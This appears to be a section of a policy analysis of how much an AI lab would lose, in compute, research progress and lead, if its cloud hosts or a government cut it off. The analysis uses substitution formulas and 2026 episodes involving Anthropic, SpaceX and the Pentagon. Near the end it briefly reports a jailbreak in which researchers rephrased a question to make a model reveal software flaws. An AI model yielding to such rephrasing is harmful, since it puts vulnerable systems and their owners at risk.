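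Parler is the closest case to a real expulsion. About a week after Amazon dropped the social network, a single page appeared with a message from its chief executive, according to CNN. The network itself returned a month later without its older posts, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). Few companies wanted Parler as a customer, and a lab that nobody wanted to host would face the same problem while needing much scarcer machines. A company that hosts want as a customer can move much faster. One Railway customer, quoted by InfoQ (2026), moved a business application to Microsoft's cloud in an emergency the day after the outage, though moving one application is a tiny job compared with moving a lab's training and serving.

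The closest case to a large host losing its capacity for months is the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, which hit Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud customers normally guard against a fire or power cut by keeping copies at two or three separate sites, which Amazon calls zones, in the same region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three Emirati zones at once, so this protection failed. Customers were responsible for keeping copies in other regions.

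At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected the recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. By contrast, Amazon said that many customers of its Bahrain region were already running from other parts of the world. Those customers could move because Amazon had spare ordinary servers elsewhere. A displaced lab would need a gigawatt of accelerators and could not count on finding that much spare capacity.

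Customers who had kept all their data in one place did worst. In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A lab in that position would lose the months of computing that had produced the files, as well as its machines. If a run using a fifth of the fleet was 60 days old and had no checkpoint elsewhere, repeating it would take another 0.4 compute-months.

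## How much of a takeoff lead would the lab lose?

A lab that suddenly lost its largest host would probably lose three to twelve weeks of progress. Leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, so a slow recovery could use up most of a lead, and a rival that took over the freed chips could catch up the rest of the way. The loss would be closer to three weeks if people still do most of the research and replacement machines come quickly, and closer to twelve if AI does the research and machines come slowly.

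### How research output falls when computing does

AI research needs labor and computing. Researchers, whether people or AI systems, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and they need computing to run the tests. A lab that loses half its computing does not necessarily lose half its progress, because its researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones sooner.

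The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, neither input can replace the other, just as extra drivers without trucks deliver nothing. Above one, a large enough supply of either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

The standard formula, called the constant elasticity of substitution function, is:

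R = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, C is computing, L is labor, and σ is the elasticity. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing counts relative to labor. The formula raises each input to the power r, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/r. When σ is 1, it simplifies to R = C^a × L^(1 − a).

If the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. If the lab then loses half its computing and σ is 1, output falls to the square root of 0.5, or 71% of its starting level. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and output falls to 1 ÷ (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/1), or 67%. The elasticity makes little difference here.

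The value of σ matters more when labor is plentiful. With 100 times as much labor and σ at 0.5, output starts at 1.98, and no amount of labor could raise it above 2. Halving the computing halves that limit, and output falls to about 50% of what it was. With σ at 1 there is no limit, and the lab keeps 71% of its output, as before.

This analysis assumes that the cutoff doesn't reduce research labor. But automated researchers run on the lost chips too. If research is fully automated, losing half the chips halves both labor and computing for experiments, so output falls by half whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Moving chips between experiments and automated researchers wouldn't help if the original split was the best one, because the same split is still best for a smaller fleet.

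### The dispute over substitution

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the labs' mix of computing and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labor can easily replace computing.

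They then accounted for models getting larger. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the best current models, a lab needs far more computing per experiment than it did in 2014. This version gave an elasticity of about zero. Four labs over a decade are too little data to choose between the two results, and outsiders have to estimate much of what labs spend. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments teach researchers what they need to know about large models.

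Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic about substitution. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, concludes that a fixed stock of chips would not stop AI from improving its own software faster and faster until late in the process. Davidson argues that economists' low estimates of substitution come from ordinary industries, where nobody has seen labor grow a hundredfold while equipment stayed the same. A huge AI workforce could also redesign experiments to need fewer chips.

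In related work, Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite, that better algorithms come only from computing power spent on experiments. In that model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper concedes that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only explosion from the start. It also models a lasting change in growth, whereas a cutoff is a sudden drop followed by a recovery.

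The dispute matters less for estimating the effect of a cutoff than for forecasting an intelligence explosion. The table shows the share of research output a lab would keep after losing half its computing, using equal weights and including both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

| Who does the research | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
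| Half people, half AI on the lab's own chips | 50% | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| 100 times the labor, none of it lost | 50% | 50% | 71% | 97% |
| AI only, on the lab's own chips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The big disagreement is in the third row, where the lab has an enormous workforce that survives the cutoff, perhaps because the lab rents a rival's AI. In the other rows, the lab keeps between half and three quarters of its output.

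The figure for a sudden cutoff is probably toward the low end of each row, because Whitfill and Wu's data cover years in which labs could plan around chip prices. A lab that loses its machines overnight needs time to replace experiments designed for the old fleet with ones that use less compute.

### What Anthropic's recent speed-up adds

The best evidence on how much AI already contributes to AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

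The estimate is imprecise. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has good reason to buy more computing to test their ideas, and that computing accounts for some of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45 and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is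 the earlier formula with σ at 1 and slightly less weight on computing. Under Tadepalli's formula, halving computing leaves 73% of progress if labor is unchanged.

The argument over whether AI labor or experiments explain faster progress is partly about regulation, since Tadepalli favors limits on research computing. The answer matters little for a displaced lab, because both depend on chips that the host can take away. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it used to, it loses two months of progress at its old pace for every month it stalls.

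### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

Anthropic's voluntary training delay is a useful comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei had also called for slower AI development in an earlier essay, in September.

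Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

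The difference arises because Anthropic keeps all its chips and can use the ones that would have been pretraining to run experiments, generate training data or improve the current models. Any better method the researchers find in those six weeks goes into the new model when its training starts. The lab does the same work in a different order, and most of it is still useful.

Forecasters have also modeled stricter limits. Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a lab's computing that goes to making its models more capable at 15%. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates in the first three rows and Larsen and Dean's rough figure in the last. An automated researcher here means AI good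 enough that a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI.

| Limit | What the lab gives up | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | No computing | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model does research | Its newest AI researchers, two weeks at a time | About 2 weeks to an automated researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
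| 60- to 90-day wait | The same, for longer | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | Most of its research computing, for as long as the cap lasts | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got broadly similar results for the waiting periods. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't independent support. They attribute the modest delays to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

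A compute cutoff is much more like a compute cap than a waiting period before deployment. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods take effect over a longer time. A cutoff also takes away the chips that a lab would otherwise use to benefit from a delay.

The formula roughly agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. In their example, a lab spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would leave that research with a little under a quarter of its previous computing. If the lab would otherwise have reached an explosion in about a year, a year's delay means that research runs at half speed. With σ at 1 and equal weights, the formula also gives about half speed (the square root of 0.23 is 0.48). The agreement is partly luck, since Larsen and Dean call their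 estimate rough and the one-year starting point is an assumption.

### From a stall to a lost lead

If the 2.5 GW lab suddenly lost its largest host, which supplied 40% of its computing, it would lose 1.1 to 2.8 months of research computing if it protected service to its customers. If AI does nearly all the research, progress stalls for the same 1.1 to 2.8 months, because output falls in proportion to the number of chips. If people do the research and σ is between 0.5 and 1, the stall is 0.6 to 1.8 months. These stalls are 7 to 30 times as long as the AI Futures Project's estimate for the late start, even though the delay in training may be no longer than in that case.

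The lead is harder to estimate. Amodei wrote that the US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of those labs, and a narrow gap supports his argument that Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice, but few people are better placed to know. Public models are an imperfect guide to the gap because labs release on different schedules and keep some of their strongest models private.

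METR's time-horizon measurements offer one way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab three months ahead would have a model with a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as its rival's.

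The table compares the stalls with a three-month lead. The last column shows how much shorter the time horizon of the lab's best model would be than without the cutoff. All the rows are based on the assumption that the lab protects its customers.

| Loss of the largest host | Who does the research | Stall, in months | Share of a three-month lead | Time horizon shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | People | 0 to 0.7 | Up to 23% | Up to 13% |
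| 90 days' notice | AI | 0 to 1.2 | Up to 40% | Up to 21% |
| No notice | People | 0.6 to 1.8 | 20% to 60% | 11% to 29% |
| No notice | AI | 1.1 to 2.8 | 37% to 93% | 19% to 42% |
| No notice, unfamiliar chips | AI | 1.7 to 3.9 | 57% to more than all of it | 28% to 53% |

Advance notice from a host protects the lab's lead better than any factor in the research formula. If every major host left at once, the lab would lose at least eight months of computing in the first year, enough to erase any plausible lead.

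An AI-run lab on familiar chips would cut the stall by more than half if it halved its service to customers. During takeoff, a lab might well decide this was worth the lost income.

Once the lab has its full fleet again, the delay does not grow by itself, and the lab follows roughly the path it would have taken, some weeks later. It may recover a little, because new chips keep arriving on schedule and the lab reaches each stage of research with slightly more computing than it would have had. But if progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lab two months behind has a time horizon about two thirds as long as its rival's. If research ran three times as fast, so that time horizons doubled every 1.2 months, the lab's would be less than a third as long.

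Takeoff may come soon enough for this to matter to current contracts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic, that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. A forecast that changed that quickly could change back. But 2027 is also the year in which SpaceX can first end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

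### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect both labs' models in much the same way, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either time horizon alone.

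Whether METR's tasks resemble research is more doubtful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

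If Naam is right, the last column of the table overstates the ability lost in a stall, and AI is further from running a lab's research than METR's trend suggests. The rows in which people do the research would apply for longer. The length of the stalls in months would not change, since it depends on lost computing and not on METR's tasks.

### Rivals with the freed chips

So far this section has counted only the ground the lab loses by slowing down. If a rival speeds up by as much as the lab slows down, the lead shrinks twice as fast, and the obvious way for a rival to speed up is to get the chips that the host took back. Parrack (2026) makes the general point about the United States and China in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that more computing means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel, and that the advantage grows as AI improves.

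Suppose the nearest rival is the same size as the displaced lab, gets the whole gigawatt, and needs a month to put it to use. If the rival uses all of it for research, its research computing rises by 57%. By the earlier formula, its research would run 22% to 25% faster if people do it and 57% faster if AI does.

If AI does the research and the displaced lab recovers slowly, then after three months the lab has lost about 1.6 months of progress and the rival has gained 1.1. A three-month lead would be gone early in the fourth month. If people do the research and the lab recovers quickly, it would still have about 1.7 months of its lead when its fleet was fully restored. But the rival would keep the extra gigawatt and continue to gain about a week every month until the lab obtained more computing capacity than it had planned to have.

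This is close to the worst case, because the freed chips may not go to the nearest rival. SpaceX, for example, might keep them for Grok. Its lab has had less computing power than Anthropic and has used its GPUs much less efficiently than Google or Meta, so the extra gigawatt would help it catch up but would have little effect on the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Renting the same machines to OpenAI would affect that gap far more.

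If the host rented the chips to ordinary businesses, no rival lab would gain directly. The displaced lab might even rent replacement machines that a rival had wanted, which would slow that rival a little. How much of its lead the lab loses therefore depends partly on why the host withdrew. A host that wanted the chips for its own AI research would benefit from the lab's delay as well as from the chips, but one that withdrew in a dispute over money would have no particular reason to help the lab's nearest competitor.

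## Would the threat of a cutoff give a host real leverage?

A host acting alone could probably use the threat of a cutoff to get higher rent from a lab that uses several hosts, but not to decide what the lab builds or sells. Governments have more leverage. In February 2026 the US government ordered every military contractor, including Anthropic's main hosts, to stop doing business with Anthropic. The hosts kept Anthropic as a customer, and the government later conceded that no law supported the order. In June it used a different power on Anthropic directly, and Anthropic complied the same day.

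### What makes a threat work

A host gains from a threat only if the lab gives in. The lab must expect to lose more from a cutoff than from meeting the demand. It must also believe the host would carry out the threat, which is hard to believe if the host would lose a great deal too. The lab also needs some assurance that giving in will settle the matter. A host that can leave on 90 days' notice keeps that right after each concession, so it could return with a new demand.

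Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of what a lab might pay. At SpaceX's full price, Anthropic's computing would cost about $4.8 billion a month. The table applies that price to the 2.5 GW lab described earlier, in the slow case, where replacement machines are hard to find.

| Host's share of the lab's computing | Compute-months lost with 90 days' notice | Compute-months lost with no notice | Cost of the computing lost with notice |
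|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.4 | $0.1 billion |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.9 | $1 billion |
| 40% | 0.9 | 2.0 | $4 billion |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.2 | $12 billion |

The lab's loss from a cutoff grows much faster than the host's share of its computing, because the lab can replace a small host during the notice period but not a large one. A host with 40% of the computing can cause a loss about forty times as large as a host with 15% can.

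If SpaceX asked Anthropic for 10% more rent on top of the current $3.1 billion a month, the increase would cost $3.7 billion in a year. That is slightly less than the $4 billion Anthropic would lose by refusing, so Anthropic would probably pay while it looked for another host. If SpaceX instead demanded that Anthropic stop selling to some large group of customers, complying could easily cost tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic would do better to leave.

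These figures count only the computing, but the lab would also lose part of its lead. During takeoff, a lab might value a few weeks of lead at far more than the rent on the chips, so the host could ask for much more.

### What the host would lose

A chip shortage gives the host more leverage because the lab struggles to find other machines, and the host can easily rent the old ones to someone else, as SpaceX told the SEC it could. A surplus reverses both conditions.

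SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for each month that Anthropic's machines stood empty. If it found new tenants during the notice period but had to accept 20% less rent, it would lose about $7.4 billion over a year, which is more than Anthropic would lose. SpaceX might lose nothing in a severe shortage, so its position weakened when GPU rents cooled in November 2026.

The host's leverage also depends on how much it needs the chips itself. If it wants them back more than it wants the rent, it will take them whatever the lab offers, and there is little to negotiate. If it much prefers the rent, the lab can ignore the threat. A host has the most leverage when it would lose only a little by cutting the lab off. It can also threaten something smaller, such as delivering new capacity late, which is more believable because the host would lose less by doing it.

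Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose more than rent by cutting it off. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported in June that Amazon had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more. Amazon's gains on Anthropic made up more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter. A cutoff that crippled Anthropic would wipe out much of the value of Amazon's stake.

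SpaceX can also end its contracts with Google and Reflection AI on 90 days' notice. If it used that right to force a concession from Anthropic, both companies would have reason to ask for longer contracts or move some work elsewhere. Taking machines back for its own use would do SpaceX less harm, since Musk has said publicly that it might do so.

American courts can cancel a concession that one company won by threatening to break a contract, if the other company had no reasonable alternative. This could protect Anthropic against a host that had promised capacity for years and had no right to withdraw it. It would help much less against SpaceX, which would only be threatening to use a right in its contract.

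A host can probably use the threat with full effect only once or twice, because a lab that gives in can spend the next year signing contracts with other hosts. The Pentagon, as a customer, did something similar when it moved most of its AI work off Claude and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider."

### The Pentagon's order to Anthropic's hosts

The 2026 dispute began over how the military could use Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This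 history comes mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

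Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The department itself would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers.

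Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the US military. Hegseth's post, read literally, forced each of them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) quotes Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calling this "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" because Amazon and Google could no longer host Claude. That fairly describes what would have happened if every host had obeyed. Anthropic would also have struggled to keep supplying the Pentagon for six months without its hosts.

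### What lawyers advised and what the hosts did

Many lawyers doubted that Hegseth had this power. Anthony Kuhn, a managing partner at Tully Rinckey, told Defense One that the relevant law deals with threats such as sabotage and back doors in computer systems, and does not let the secretary bar private companies from working with each other. He added that Anthropic could sue contractors who cut ties on Hegseth's word. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argued that both the label and the ban on contractors' private dealings went beyond the law.

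Advice to contractors was more cautious. In March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told them to check their contracts for supply-chain clauses and warned that government customers might tell them to keep Anthropic's products out of covered work. Several other firms suggested that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4 and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. Amodei said that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and Microsoft said it would keep offering Claude to everyone except the Department of War. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google and Amazon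 had made similar statements by March 6. All three kept selling Claude through their own platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

The hosts gave these assurances after the narrower letter arrived, so they never had to defy Hegseth's original order openly. They also had strong financial reasons to read that order narrowly. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, had a ceiling of $9 billion when they won it in 2022. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion.

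Companies with less at stake were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the order. One partner switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Judge Lin pointed out another way the department could enforce such an order. It has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly stop hiring companies that kept working with Anthropic. A host that lost a contract this way might never be able to prove why.

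### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The California case concerned the defense procurement law that Hegseth first used. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, and a week later the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, restored Anthropic's access. On August 27 Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government conceded in the litigation that no statute supported the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. It also acknowledged that the supply-chain label does not stop defense contractors from using Anthropic's products commercially, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* by the law firm Wiley.

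The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to pause the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's wartime needs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the label in a 2-1 vote.

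*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority decided that a company can count as a risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for deceptive, hostile acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could count as a risk just by being willing to enforce contract terms that the department considers too restrictive. CCIA represents companies that might face the same treatment, but its summary is clear and quotes both sides.

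The department's supporters stress its need for reliable suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over the AI's lawful uses. This is a good argument for the department to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why Amazon should have to stop renting chips to Anthropic for civilian work.

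On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chains under the 2018 law. The ban that threatened Anthropic's hosting remains blocked, and it would not be revived if Anthropic loses in the D.C. Circuit.

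The threat of the February order did not change Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had said that dropping the two restrictions would betray its founding purpose, so it had a strong reason to refuse. The government also gave it little reason to expect that giving in would help. Trump announced the punishment before the deadline, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models even if it accepted the department's terms.

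### The June directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. It switched both models off by the end of the day, and its older models stayed available.

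Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it said other companies' models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code.

The government lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). During that time Anthropic kept its machines and could use them for other work, so it lost far less than it would have if its hosts had cut it off.

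The June order worked quickly because the government gave it to the lab and needed nothing from Amazon, Google or anyone else. It also relied on export-control law, which carries criminal penalties, so a company that receives such an order will normally comply before contesting it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Moving Claude to another host would not have helped, because the order applied wherever the models ran.

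An order like this could also slow research. Anthropic's foreign employees, like its customers, lost access to its best models. During takeoff, when those models would do much of the lab's research, a longer order would stall part of its work even if all its chips kept running.

### One host, several hosts, or one order

The table compares four ways of threatening a lab. The first row uses the estimates for Anthropic and SpaceX, and the rest draw on the two episodes of 2026 and on general American law.

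| Who acts | What the lab would lose | What it would cost whoever acts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | Up to about 40% of its computing, for months | Rent, the value of any stake in the lab, other tenants' trust | The contract, and rival hosts that want the lab's business |
| Several hosts by agreement | Nearly all its computing | The same for each host, and possible antitrust penalties | Antitrust law, and the profit a host could make by breaking ranks |
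| A government, through the hosts | Nearly all its computing | Little money, but the government might lose the lab's models too | Whether a law allows it, and how the hosts' lawyers read it |
| A government, through the lab | Whatever the order covers, within hours | The same | Courts, but usually only after the lab has complied |

A lab can largely remove any single host's leverage by using many hosts. If each host supplies 15% of the computing, the lab loses almost nothing when one leaves with 90 days' notice. Each host also knows that its rivals would be glad to take the lab's business. To get this protection, the lab has to keep its software ready for several kinds of chip and commit to minimum payments to several companies.

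Spreading its spending across several hosts doesn't fully protect a lab. A host with a small share of the computing could still have the only cluster large enough for the lab's main training run, or the only copy of its research data. A lab that wants to be safe therefore has to spread its most important work too.

Hosts might keep their leverage if they acted together, because a lab refused by all five of the biggest owners of AI computing would have few places to go. But a voluntary agreement among them is unlikely to hold. American antitrust law can punish competitors that agree to refuse a customer, and a displaced lab would pay a very high rent to the first host that broke the agreement.

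A government order solves that problem for the hosts, because each of them faces a penalty for staying with the lab. The February order lacked a legal basis, and the hosts had good reasons and enough legal cover to stay. An order with a firm legal basis would probably have a very different result. American companies routinely stop serving foreign businesses that the government puts on a sanctions list, even at a loss. Nobody has tested whether the government could lawfully do the same to a domestic AI lab.

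Using many American hosts would not protect a lab from such an order. The lab could rent from hosts abroad, but those hosts might depend on chips that the US government can restrict, and an order to the lab itself would still apply.

A host that cannot afford to cut a lab off might also ask the government to act. Media reports in June traced the Fable 5 directive to Amazon, whose researchers found they could get the model to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question and took the finding to the White House. By some accounts Amazon told Anthropic first, and it may have acted out of concern. But Amazon also sells models that compete with Claude, and David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases." Whatever Amazon's motive, Anthropic lost its two newest models for more than two weeks, and Amazon gave up no rent because it withdrew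 no chips.
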